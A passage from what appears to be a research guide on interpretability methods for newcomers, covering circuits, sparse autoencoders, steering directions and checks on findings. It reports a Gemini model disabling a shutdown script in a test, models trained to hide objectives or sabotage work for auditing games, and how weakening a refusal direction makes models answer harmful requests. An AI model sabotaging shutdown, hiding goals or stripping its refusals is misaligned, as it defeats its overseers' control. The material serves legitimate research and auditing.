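| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The test caused this result by switching off everything outside the circuit, which removed the information that leads the full model to make mistakes. The circuit has a route for detecting that John repeats but none for Mary, since Mary never repeats in the original sentences. When the researchers looked for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the same heads, with 92% of the connections shared in one case and 85% in the other. They concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the list of heads, but the simple rule meant to explain them doesn't generalise.

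Automated methods can do much worse. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports circuits for IOI that an algorithm found in GPT-2 by keeping 5% of the connections. One circuit, found using sentences with two people, had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. The score of 0.07 suggests that the method had hardly found a circuit that could transfer.

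The evidence on training and model size is more encouraging. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed IOI and three other tasks through the training of the Pythia models. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one after 30 billion, while other heads took over. The overall IOI algorithm stayed much the same during training and in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. A newcomer should therefore expect a claim like "name movers copy the answer" to stay true longer than one like "head 6 in layer 4 copies the answer".

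The circuits also differed between models. Copy suppression heads helped with IOI in Pythia but hurt in GPT-2, and the 160-million-parameter Pythia model used no duplicate token heads. Tigges and colleagues tested one family of models on tasks that even small models can do, and warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

### What to do after finding a circuit

Nanda complained that a finished circuit in this line of work rarely left a clear next question. Someone who has explained 87% of a behaviour can look for the remaining 13% or start on another task, and neither is likely to reveal much about the model as a whole. In the worst case Merullo and colleagues described, a model would use a different mechanism for each task, and a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. Whole attention heads are also crude units of analysis. The IOI circuit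 also leaves out the MLPs, although removing every MLP after the first layer destroys the model's ability to do the task.

Anthropic responded by changing the units from whole heads to features, which its researchers trace in attribution graphs. Researchers can then start with a puzzling answer from a large model, as in the work on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Hanna, in *Google PhD Fellowship*, hopes that circuits made of features can show whether language models plan ahead and how they come to write reasoning that doesn't match what they did. He also warns that the technique is complicated and needs a lot of compute.

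In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao says he thinks this approach gives up some rigour to work on frontier models. His team at OpenAI changed the model instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

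One of their circuits closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The first MLP computes two values at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The circuit has nine connections and 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels.

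Gao compares the size of such circuits with that of the IOI circuit, but they come from different tasks as well as different models. In a fairer comparison from the same paper, on the same 20 tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

A second circuit led to a prediction about when the model would fail. The model has to close either a flat list, which needs one bracket, or a list inside another list, which needs two. It estimates the depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, but two among forty give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten. Long nested lists should therefore make the model close only one bracket, and they did. They also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so the circuit from a sparse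 model had revealed a weakness in models that are not sparse.

The researchers explained only three circuits by hand, all chosen because they looked simple. They haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. They also have early results from linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary model to help explain the ordinary one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the idea to single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models.

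IOI remains a popular test case. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) shows that a model trained only on this task can solve it perfectly with one layer and two heads. So the 26 heads that GPT-2 Small uses for IOI reflect how that model learned the task alongside everything else, and a researcher couldn't have predicted them from the task alone. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses IOI to study the prompts that GPT-2 Small gets wrong, partly because the results can be compared with earlier work on the circuit.

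This familiarity now complicates testing AI agents as interpretability researchers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes GPT-5's description of the circuit, which lists the main types of head, gives individual head numbers and refers to published tutorials, but credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood. A beginner who asks an AI assistant to find this circuit can't easily tell whether it ran the right experiments or remembered the answer.

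## Early projects on features, directions and odd behaviour in larger models

Attention heads are poor units of explanation because many perform several functions. From 2023, many newcomers instead studied directions in a model's activations and linked them to behaviour that users notice, such as refusing a request or inventing a fact. Several of these projects came out of MATS, and other researchers have since reused, corrected or narrowed some of the findings.

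### Sparse autoencoders as a starter topic

The idea of using SAEs came from a mentor. In 2022 Lee Sharkey and two colleagues reported that an SAE could recover the true features of artificial data. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) asked whether an SAE would also work on a language model in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. MATS supported Hoagy Cunningham, and Sharkey was a co-author.

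They worked mainly with two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and trained each SAE to minimise

loss = reconstruction error + *α* × sum of the feature activations

A larger *α* leaves fewer features active but makes the copy of the activations less accurate. A training run took less than an hour on one GPU, so beginners could easily repeat it.

To score a feature, the researchers had GPT-4 describe it from passages where it was active. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. A feature for words beginning with W scored 0.55. Another, which GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so the description failed to predict its activity. On average, SAE features scored higher than the model's own dimensions, random directions and two standard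 statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one.

The copies also lost information. Replacing one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the SAE's copies raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The same design did badly on MLP layers, where many features never became active. Using separate weights to detect and write features kept more of them active but didn't solve the problem.

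Anthropic published its own SAE results in October 2023 and applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. Many researchers then worked on refinements. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites gated, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which differ in how they select or organise features. Bart Bussmann, who in 2023 had signed up for one of the easiest of Nanda's 200 problems, is first author of the BatchTopK and Matryoshka papers.

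The early papers answered the open question of whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would work at all on large models. Later papers often only improved error scores, from which Google DeepMind's team had learned little. The team reduced its SAE work because the technique no longer seemed useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

Cunningham and colleagues had already found that accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly as they varied *α*, with no setting that stood out as the right one. They took this as some evidence that there isn't a single correct way to divide activations into features. Later researchers found that two large SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. A newcomer who spent three months on a slightly better SAE in 2025 was therefore improving a method with a more basic problem, which was that the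 features it found depended heavily on the random starting point.

SAE papers still appear, including *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026). Cunningham later moved to Anthropic and worked on probes. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this work showed that probes perform well on frontier models, even at detecting requests for help with serious bioweapons.

### Refusal as a single direction

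Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied what happens inside a chat model when it refuses a request. They examined 13 open models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and in each they found one direction that strongly influenced refusal. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when Gemma 7B was asked for three health benefits of yoga with the direction strengthened, it replied that the information could be dangerous. Weakening the direction made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

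To measure refusal, the researchers could count replies containing phrases such as "I'm sorry", but a reply without them might be harmful, harmless or nonsense. They therefore had a second model judge whether each reply was safe.

The claim fits in the title and is easy to test on another model, which probably helped it spread. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) extended it beyond English.

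Other researchers qualified the claim within about a year. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in many languages, describes two of the corrections. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model tricked into answering may still represent the request as harmful.

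Both corrections are compatible with the original experiments, because changing one direction can show that it matters but not that it is the only one that does. The distinction between harmfulness and refusal is also useful in practice. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his team could still detect harmful requests after such tricks by probing for harmfulness earlier in the model, though he added that people had had little chance to try to fool these probes.

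### Recognising a name

Oscar Obeso also co-led a project that combined SAEs with the refusal work. A chat model asked about an obscure athlete may reply that it has no information, or it may invent an answer. Earlier research had mostly explained how models recall facts. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied what happens when a model lacks the relevant facts.

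They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and the researchers discarded the rest. They then used published SAEs to give each feature a score:

separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A hypothetical feature active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 0.85 for players. The researchers chose the feature whose lowest score across the four categories was highest. This ruled out features that only detect, for example, obscure films. They found a feature for known names in the same way, but subtracted the rate for unknown names from the rate for known ones.

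The unknown-name feature was active on "Wilson Brown", a basketball player who doesn't exist, and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". When the researchers strengthened it, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. They also strengthened ten random features for comparison. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown when it would otherwise have declined to answer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

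The researchers also traced part of the mechanism. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, later attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name attended less to that name. The SAEs came from the base model, the version before chat training, but their features changed the chat model's behaviour, which suggests that chat training reused an existing mechanism.

A separate uncertainty feature was less useful. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would rank them correctly about 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That is too low to reliably warn of invented facts.

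Google DeepMind cites entity recognition as an example of the unexpected things SAEs can reveal. Nanda leads the team and co-wrote the paper, so this isn't an independent endorsement. But the example shows how SAEs could remain useful after work on improving them had become less informative. Ferrando and colleagues began with a question about made-up answers and used the SAE to investigate it.

### What reasoning training adds

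In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a reasoning model learns new skills, such as checking an intermediate result, or learns when to use skills its base model already has.

To separate these possibilities, they built a hybrid in several steps:

1. They trained a very small SAE on sentences from the reasoning model's written solutions. They tried between 5 and 50 categories and settled on 5 to 15 for each model, since more added little.
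2. For each category, they found a steering vector that produces that kind of reasoning in the base model.
3. The base model then solved a problem. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to apply.

They measured success by how much of the difference in accuracy the hybrid recovered:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) ÷ (reasoning model − base)

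The results depended heavily on the reasoning model's training method. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own successful answers, while distillation trains it to imitate another model's solutions. The table compares two reasoning models built from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on school maths problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH500).

| Training | Test | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
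|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Distillation | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across all the models and three maths tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled ones. The title is therefore too broad, because "learn when" describes only the reinforcement learning models well.

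The controls were good. In the two models the researchers checked, random vectors of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model, and choosing the category at random cut the share of the gap recovered from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. But the hybrid also needs the reasoning model to show where the two models differ, so the base model isn't working alone. Venhoff and colleagues admit that the poor results for distillation may partly reflect a failure to find the right vectors.

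The paper's statement of who did what is unusually helpful for judging a mentor's role. Constantin Venhoff developed the main ideas and worked on "many iterations of the hybrid model", while Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Philip Torr gave advice and feedback. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, after an earlier version went through review at a 2025 workshop.

### The Assistant as a direction

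Jack Lindsey's MATS project on the character that a chat model plays began with a month or two of open exploration and became a paper in January 2026. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a hive. The models answered the same 240 questions in each role, and the researchers averaged the activations to get a vector for each role.

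The roles differed most along a direction with ghosts and bards at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' normal activations lay close to the consultants' end. The order of the roles along this direction was very similar in all three models (correlations above 0.92), but the third most important direction meant something quite different in Gemma than in the other two.

The researchers ended up using a simpler version, which subtracts the average activation for the roles from the average for the normal Assistant. It worked equally well, and they thought it was more likely to transfer to other models.

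In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing. They drifted away when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. Models further from the Assistant gave harmful answers more often, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). A model moved about equally far from the Assistant when playing an angel or a demon, but it was more harmful as the demon.

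Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent the drift. Steering the model all the time would also change its behaviour when nothing was wrong, so they intervened only when its position along the direction fell below a threshold *τ*:

new position = the larger of the old position and *τ*

If *τ* is 5, a position of 3 becomes 5 and a position of 8 stays the same. On prompts that asked the model to play a harmful character, this adjustment cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. That figure comes from the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds, so the reduction may be smaller on new prompts.

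Casademunt and Juang worked on the related problem of controlling what a model learns from fine-tuning, which can also change its character in unintended ways. One of Google DeepMind's example proxy tasks is a version of this problem, in which the researcher tries, without changing the training data, to stop a model from becoming broadly malicious after narrow training. The researcher can test a new method by training the model with and without it, then comparing both skill at the narrow task and behaviour elsewhere.

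### Strange tokens and their cause

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found the subject of *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* by accident, during a two-month MATS project on generating prompts that make a language model produce a chosen word. They clustered the vectors that GPT models use for tokens and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. They expected typical examples, such as an ordinary animal name in a cluster of animals, but kept finding the same odd strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan".

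Rumbelow and Watkins wrongly guessed that these tokens had the shortest vectors. Many of the vectors were among the closest to the average for all 50,257 tokens. Web searches explained little, so the pair asked ChatGPT to repeat the strings. It repeated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", and a version of GPT-3 answered a similar request with "You're a jerk."

Rumbelow and Watkins then tested every token and narrowed the list to 374 that the models failed to repeat. About 241 were only fragments of words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". The other 133 or so were truly strange, and many looked like text from online shops, Reddit or game logs. They suggested that OpenAI had used such text to build its list of tokens but left much of it out of the training data, so that the models had hardly ever seen these tokens. They called this a partial explanation and couldn't say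 why the tokens clustered together.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) turned the suggestion into a detection method. In many models, the input vector of a token that never appears in training stays small or shrinks towards zero. The output vectors of such tokens all receive similar updates, which helps explain why they lie close together. A researcher can therefore find suspicious tokens from the weights alone, then confirm them by asking the model to repeat them.

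Land and Bartolo checked their measure of under-trained tokens on OLMo, a model with public training data. The measure closely followed how often each token had appeared in training. When they tested the 993 most suspicious tokens, they confirmed 175 as under-trained. Testing all 49,575 raised the total only to 191.

Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The problem was often worse when developers reused a token list made for different data. GPT-J uses GPT-2's list and had 200 confirmed cases, compared with 67 in GPT-2's largest version. Google's Gemma team fixed a related fault after Land and Bartolo reported it.

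The strange replies didn't last. By mid-February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins noted that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT. But the explanation for the replies carried over to other models. MATS counts 18 citations for the post, a modest number for a finding that led to a working tool. It lists the authors as Cooper and Watkins, because Rumbelow also publishes as Jessica Cooper.

### An odd behaviour with a simple explanation

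Google DeepMind's study of apparent self-preservation in Gemini 2.5 Pro also started from surprising behaviour, though experienced researchers ran it. The model stopped disabling the shutdown script once the team clarified its instructions, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that it had been "just really confused".

More elaborate methods might have made the wrong explanation look stronger. Suppose a newcomer had built a steering vector from stories about machines that fear being switched off, and found that subtracting it reduced the sabotage. Subtracting the vector might simply have made the model more obedient, but the result would have seemed to confirm self-preservation. Editing the prompt tested the rival explanation directly, and a beginner can do that without access to a model's activations.

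### What the successful projects had in common

| Project | What was new | How others could check it | Senior researcher among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | An existing idea applied to language models | Train one on a small model | Lee Sharkey |
| Refusal | A simple claim about a familiar behaviour | Strengthen the direction and count refusals | Neel Nanda |
| Entity recognition | A question about invented answers | Steer with a feature from a published SAE | Neel Nanda |
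| Reasoning training | A recent kind of model | Build a hybrid, which takes much more work | Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy, Philip Torr |
| The Assistant | A question about a model's character | Subtract two averages and steer | Jack Lindsey |
| Strange tokens | An anomaly found by accident | Ask a model to repeat a token | None |

A mentor's access to unreleased models seems to have mattered least. All six projects used models that outsiders could download or query. This includes the Assistant project, even though Google DeepMind partly attributes Lindsey's success with open exploration to his early access. Lindsey's judgement may still have been essential. Computing power may have been too, since the largest of the three models had 70 billion parameters.

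These projects depended more on asking new questions than on having new models. Only the work on reasoning training needed a recent kind of model. SAEs first worked on small models, and researchers could have found the strange tokens in GPT-2 at any time since 2019.

Nearly all these researchers tested their explanation by changing something inside the model. The researchers who found isolated circuits in GPT-2 Small did this too, so an intervention alone doesn't make a project productive. One difference is that the refusal and strange-token findings were simple claims that someone else could check on another model in an afternoon. This makes the claims more likely to be reused and corrected, and is probably the most useful feature for a beginner to copy. The risk is that a claim simple enough to spread may be slightly oversimplified, as in the refusal paper and the title of the reasoning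 paper.

Six well-known successes are weak evidence for any ranking. Nanda co-wrote three of the papers, so their shared features may reflect his preferences or how he selected applicants. Other newcomers presumably made simple claims that failed on the second model they tried, and published nothing. The papers also leave out most of what the researchers abandoned. Rumbelow and Watkins did record their wrong guess in a blog post, but Venhoff's many earlier hybrids are mentioned mainly in a phrase in the credits.

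The Assistant paper and the conference version of the reasoning paper both date from 2026. Other researchers took about a year to find the limits of the refusal claim, so similar corrections to these two papers may still come.

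## Experiments that test whether a finding is real and carries over

A newcomer can follow a published method correctly and still get a result that means very little. A probe may be accurate, but no more so than one trained on a random network, and a steering vector may change the text no better than a one-line instruction would. For each of the common faults, researchers have found an experiment that exposes it and takes fairly little work. Two of the best-known of these experiments came out of MATS projects, so testing other people's findings can be a good first project.

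### Untrained networks as a control

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content, but it had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

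*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has this problem and a harder one, where a result can be far better than chance but no better than an untrained network would give. The researchers trained linear probes on BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. They then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the real model was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. This can happen because a random network still produces different activations for "terrible" and "wonderful", and the probe can learn which is which.

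The test itself is simple:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (number of random networks + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

Which parts of a model to randomise depends on the claim. To test a probe that predicts the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations, researchers kept the model's token vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. Training therefore added some geographic information to the later layers, but comparing the probe only with guessing would have greatly overestimated how much.

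Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this kind of control on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each sampled feature, and the researchers tested whether the description could be used to identify words that activate the feature. In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions scored about the same.

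The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. This suggests that the earlier scores depended on each token having a fixed vector. Even in a random network, the word "Tuesday" always starts from the same vector, so an SAE can find an easily described "Tuesday" feature although the network has learned nothing about days.

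Trained and random models did differ on another measurement. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, while in random ones they stayed tied to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score for descriptions can't show that SAEs find something real in trained models, but they don't conclude that SAEs find nothing real there.

The unlearning method RMU worked equally well with a random direction, which undermined the explanation of why it worked but not the method itself. A beginner whose steering vector does no better than a random one should likewise ask whether the result rules out the method or only the explanation.

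### Simpler methods

A finding can beat every random control and still be less useful than a simpler method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they chose the best of five ordinary kinds of probe on one set of data and measured its accuracy on another. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the options, and the final scores should have risen if SAEs helped.

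The procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes had no overall advantage when training examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong. They often did worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (0.99, where 0.5 is guessing) but scored only 0.64 on the text's French translation.

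The researchers also showed how easily a weak baseline can make a method look successful. An Anthropic team had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that combine information from every token in a passage. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes do this but restricted ordinary probes to the last token, the SAE probes did better on 19.6% of tasks. When ordinary probes could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%, so the restriction had accounted for more than half of the SAE probes' wins.

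Google DeepMind's negative results with SAEs, published the following month, suggested the same conclusion. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Nanda was a senior author of both.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, come from a different group and compared methods of steering. They used two Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts for each of the layers they studied. A language model gave every steered reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. A reply that does nothing but repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore earns nothing. The researchers also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text:

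| Method | Steering (maximum 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words in the text | – | 0.914 |

The linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering, so a direction that reveals a concept may be nearly useless for controlling it. The method in the last row, counting words, requires no access to the model, so even a detection score of 0.91 on this data is not evidence about what happens inside the model.

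Negative results need fair tests too. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that SAE features had done badly at steering because many had poor labels. They relabelled features using the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts and kept the best matches. Steering with these worked almost as well as a standard form of fine-tuning, but still worse than prompting. The improvement shows that the original score depended partly on the quality of the labels. It may look larger than it would in ordinary use, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose which features to test, while Wu and colleagues started from a list of concepts.

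### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to test every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer and, for each circuit, an average of 536 consistent ways to read its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of the same network, most of them incompatible.

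The median number of these explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging for language models because they learn many tasks. But nobody can count every circuit in a language model, so nobody knows how much this reduces the problem there.

Méloux and colleagues consider it reasonable to accept an explanation that predicts and controls a model's behaviour, even if rival explanations also fit. But a researcher who wants to say what the model is actually doing needs an experiment for which the rival explanations predict different results.

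The completeness test that Wang and colleagues ran on their "Mary" and "John" circuit is one such experiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why preferring the smallest circuit can't replace this test. Its example is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units and outputs 1 when either unit is 1. Each unit alone gives every answer correctly, and the two one-unit circuits are equally small. Forcing one unit to 0 when the input is 1 reveals the other unit, because the network still outputs 1.

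Two circuits can also both be right if a model handles different examples of a task in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* groups prompts that seem to involve similar computation, then finds a circuit for each group. A beginner can do a rough version by splitting the prompts by sentence type and checking whether the same components matter in each group.

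### A patch that creates its own effect

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole component, and use an optimiser to find the direction that changes the model's answer most. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a search can find a direction the model doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. Given an input *x*, the units hold *x*, 0 and *x*. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals *x*. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 3 and patches in activations from a run on 7, but only along the direction that mixes the first two units equally:

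| Run | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 3 | 3, 0, 3 | 3 |
| Input 7 | 7, 0, 7 | 7 |
| Input 3, patched from 7 | 5, 2, 3 | 2 × 2 + 3 = 7 |

The third unit still holds 3 after the patch, even though it is the only unit that normally carries the input to the output. The patch seems to work perfectly because it took a difference from a unit that does nothing and used it to switch on a unit that is normally silent.

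The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small on the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" or "John". Makelov and colleagues searched the MLP in layer 8, which isn't part of the published circuit, for a direction that encodes which name comes first. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP increased it by 8%. A large effect from patching part of a component is suspicious when patching the whole component doesn't change the result the same way.

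They confirmed the suspicion with linear algebra. At least three quarters of the dimensions inside this MLP have no influence on its output. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that lay in those dimensions, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. For comparison, they found a direction in the residual stream that the model does seem to use. Its effect was 140.7%, enough to reverse the average preference, and remained at 127.5% after the same treatment.

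Researchers who developed the search method replied that such a direction still predicts and controls the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute comes down to what the explanation is for, which seems right. A direction like this could be acceptable for changing an answer, but it is bad evidence that layer 8's MLP stores the order of the names.

### Models with a planted secret

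None of these tests includes a known right answer to check a finding against, but researchers can create one by planting it in a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to produce whatever it had learned automated raters reward, even where users wouldn't want it, and hid this objective from four teams of investigators. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and didn't find it.

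The result doesn't establish that SAEs were responsible for the successful teams' results, because those teams used SAEs but also searched the training data and questioned the model. The same three teams had both the weights and the data, so the game can't show which kind of access mattered more. Four teams are also too few to compare methods.

AI agents can play many more rounds. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one agent that uncovered a model's hidden goal and another that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess when asked. They gave an investigating agent different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models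 to write varied prompts for the target, which requires no access to the target's internals.

Planted behaviours were much easier to find when the model had learned them from synthetic documents than when it had learned them from demonstrations. Anthropic also ran a blind game with three models that it had trained to sabotage its work but not to hide the sabotage. Catching those models would be weak evidence that an audit can catch a model that does hide it.

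*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies the same idea to predicting behaviour. A tool gets credit only for how much better an AI agent predicts with it than without it. The paper warns that success with planted behaviours may not transfer to ones that arise naturally. Planted behaviours are still useful to beginners. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, so a newcomer can check whether a method recovers a known answer before relying on it where the answer is unknown.

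### A day of checks

A beginner can run most of these tests in a day on a small model. They can skip the tests while looking for ideas, but should run them before telling people about a result.

1. Write down the claim and a result that would count against it. Set aside some prompts that played no part in finding the effect.
2. Compare the result with a strong baseline, such as a carefully worded instruction in the prompt.
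3. Repeat the experiment with 20 random vectors of the same length or, for a probe, 20 networks with random weights. If the original result came from trying many layers and strengths, give each random version the same search.
4. Think of a rival explanation and run an experiment on which the two disagree. If the result depends on patching one direction, patch the whole component as well.
5. Use the prompts set aside at the start, then try a second model.

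In a hypothetical example, a student makes a steering vector from a small chat model's hesitant and confident answers, then adds it while the model answers 100 new questions. The number of hedged answers rises from 12 to 41. The student claims to have found the direction that represents the model's uncertainty.

If the claim is right, the vector should increase hedging mostly on questions the model can't answer. The rival explanation is that it makes every answer sound hesitant. The student therefore uses 50 questions that the model normally gets right and 50 that it gets wrong:

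| Condition | Hedged, normally right | Hedged, normally wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Student's vector | 20 | 21 | 41 |
| Best of 20 random vectors | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Instruction to admit uncertainty | 15 | 43 | 58 |

The vector passes the random control, since none of the 20 random vectors reached 41 and *p* is 1/21. The instruction produces more hedging than the vector does, which would be a decisive objection if the student were proposing a new way to make models hedge, but the claim was about what the direction represents. The results on the two sets of questions contradict that claim. The vector added 15 hedged answers where the model was normally right and 14 where it was normally wrong, so its effect doesn't depend on whether the model knows the answer.

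The student then builds the same kind of vector for a second model, where hedging rises only from 9 to 15, while the best random vector reaches 18. The student has therefore shown only that one vector makes one model sound hesitant, which is an isolated finding. But the instruction added 10 hedged answers in one column and 36 in the other, so the first model must have some information about which questions it is likely to get wrong. Locating that information would be a better project than the original one.

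Even if the vector had passed every check, the student would still not know whether the result mattered, because the checks test only whether a finding is true and how widely it holds. For example, a researcher could find an attention head that responds only to semicolons, confirm the result against random controls, rule out every rival explanation and find similar heads in ten other models, and the finding might still be of no use to anyone.

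## What training programmes' records show

Training programmes see first projects from the start, including those that never lead to a paper, so they are well placed to find out how often newcomers' projects succeed and which kinds do best. Most of what they publish is instead about how many people applied, how participants rated the programme and where they work now. MATS has published the most, in enough detail to show why the obvious figures are hard to interpret.

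### Two short projects before the paper

Before newcomers write a paper with Neel Nanda at MATS, they complete two shorter projects, which he uses to decide whether to take them. In a comment quoted in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, he said that he relies heavily on a work task for admissions and does no interviews. MATS's retrospective on its winter 2023–24 programme (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) gives numbers for an early version of the process. The table compares these numbers with his plans for the 2025 round.

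| Stage | Winter 2023–24 | 2025 plans |
|---|---|---|
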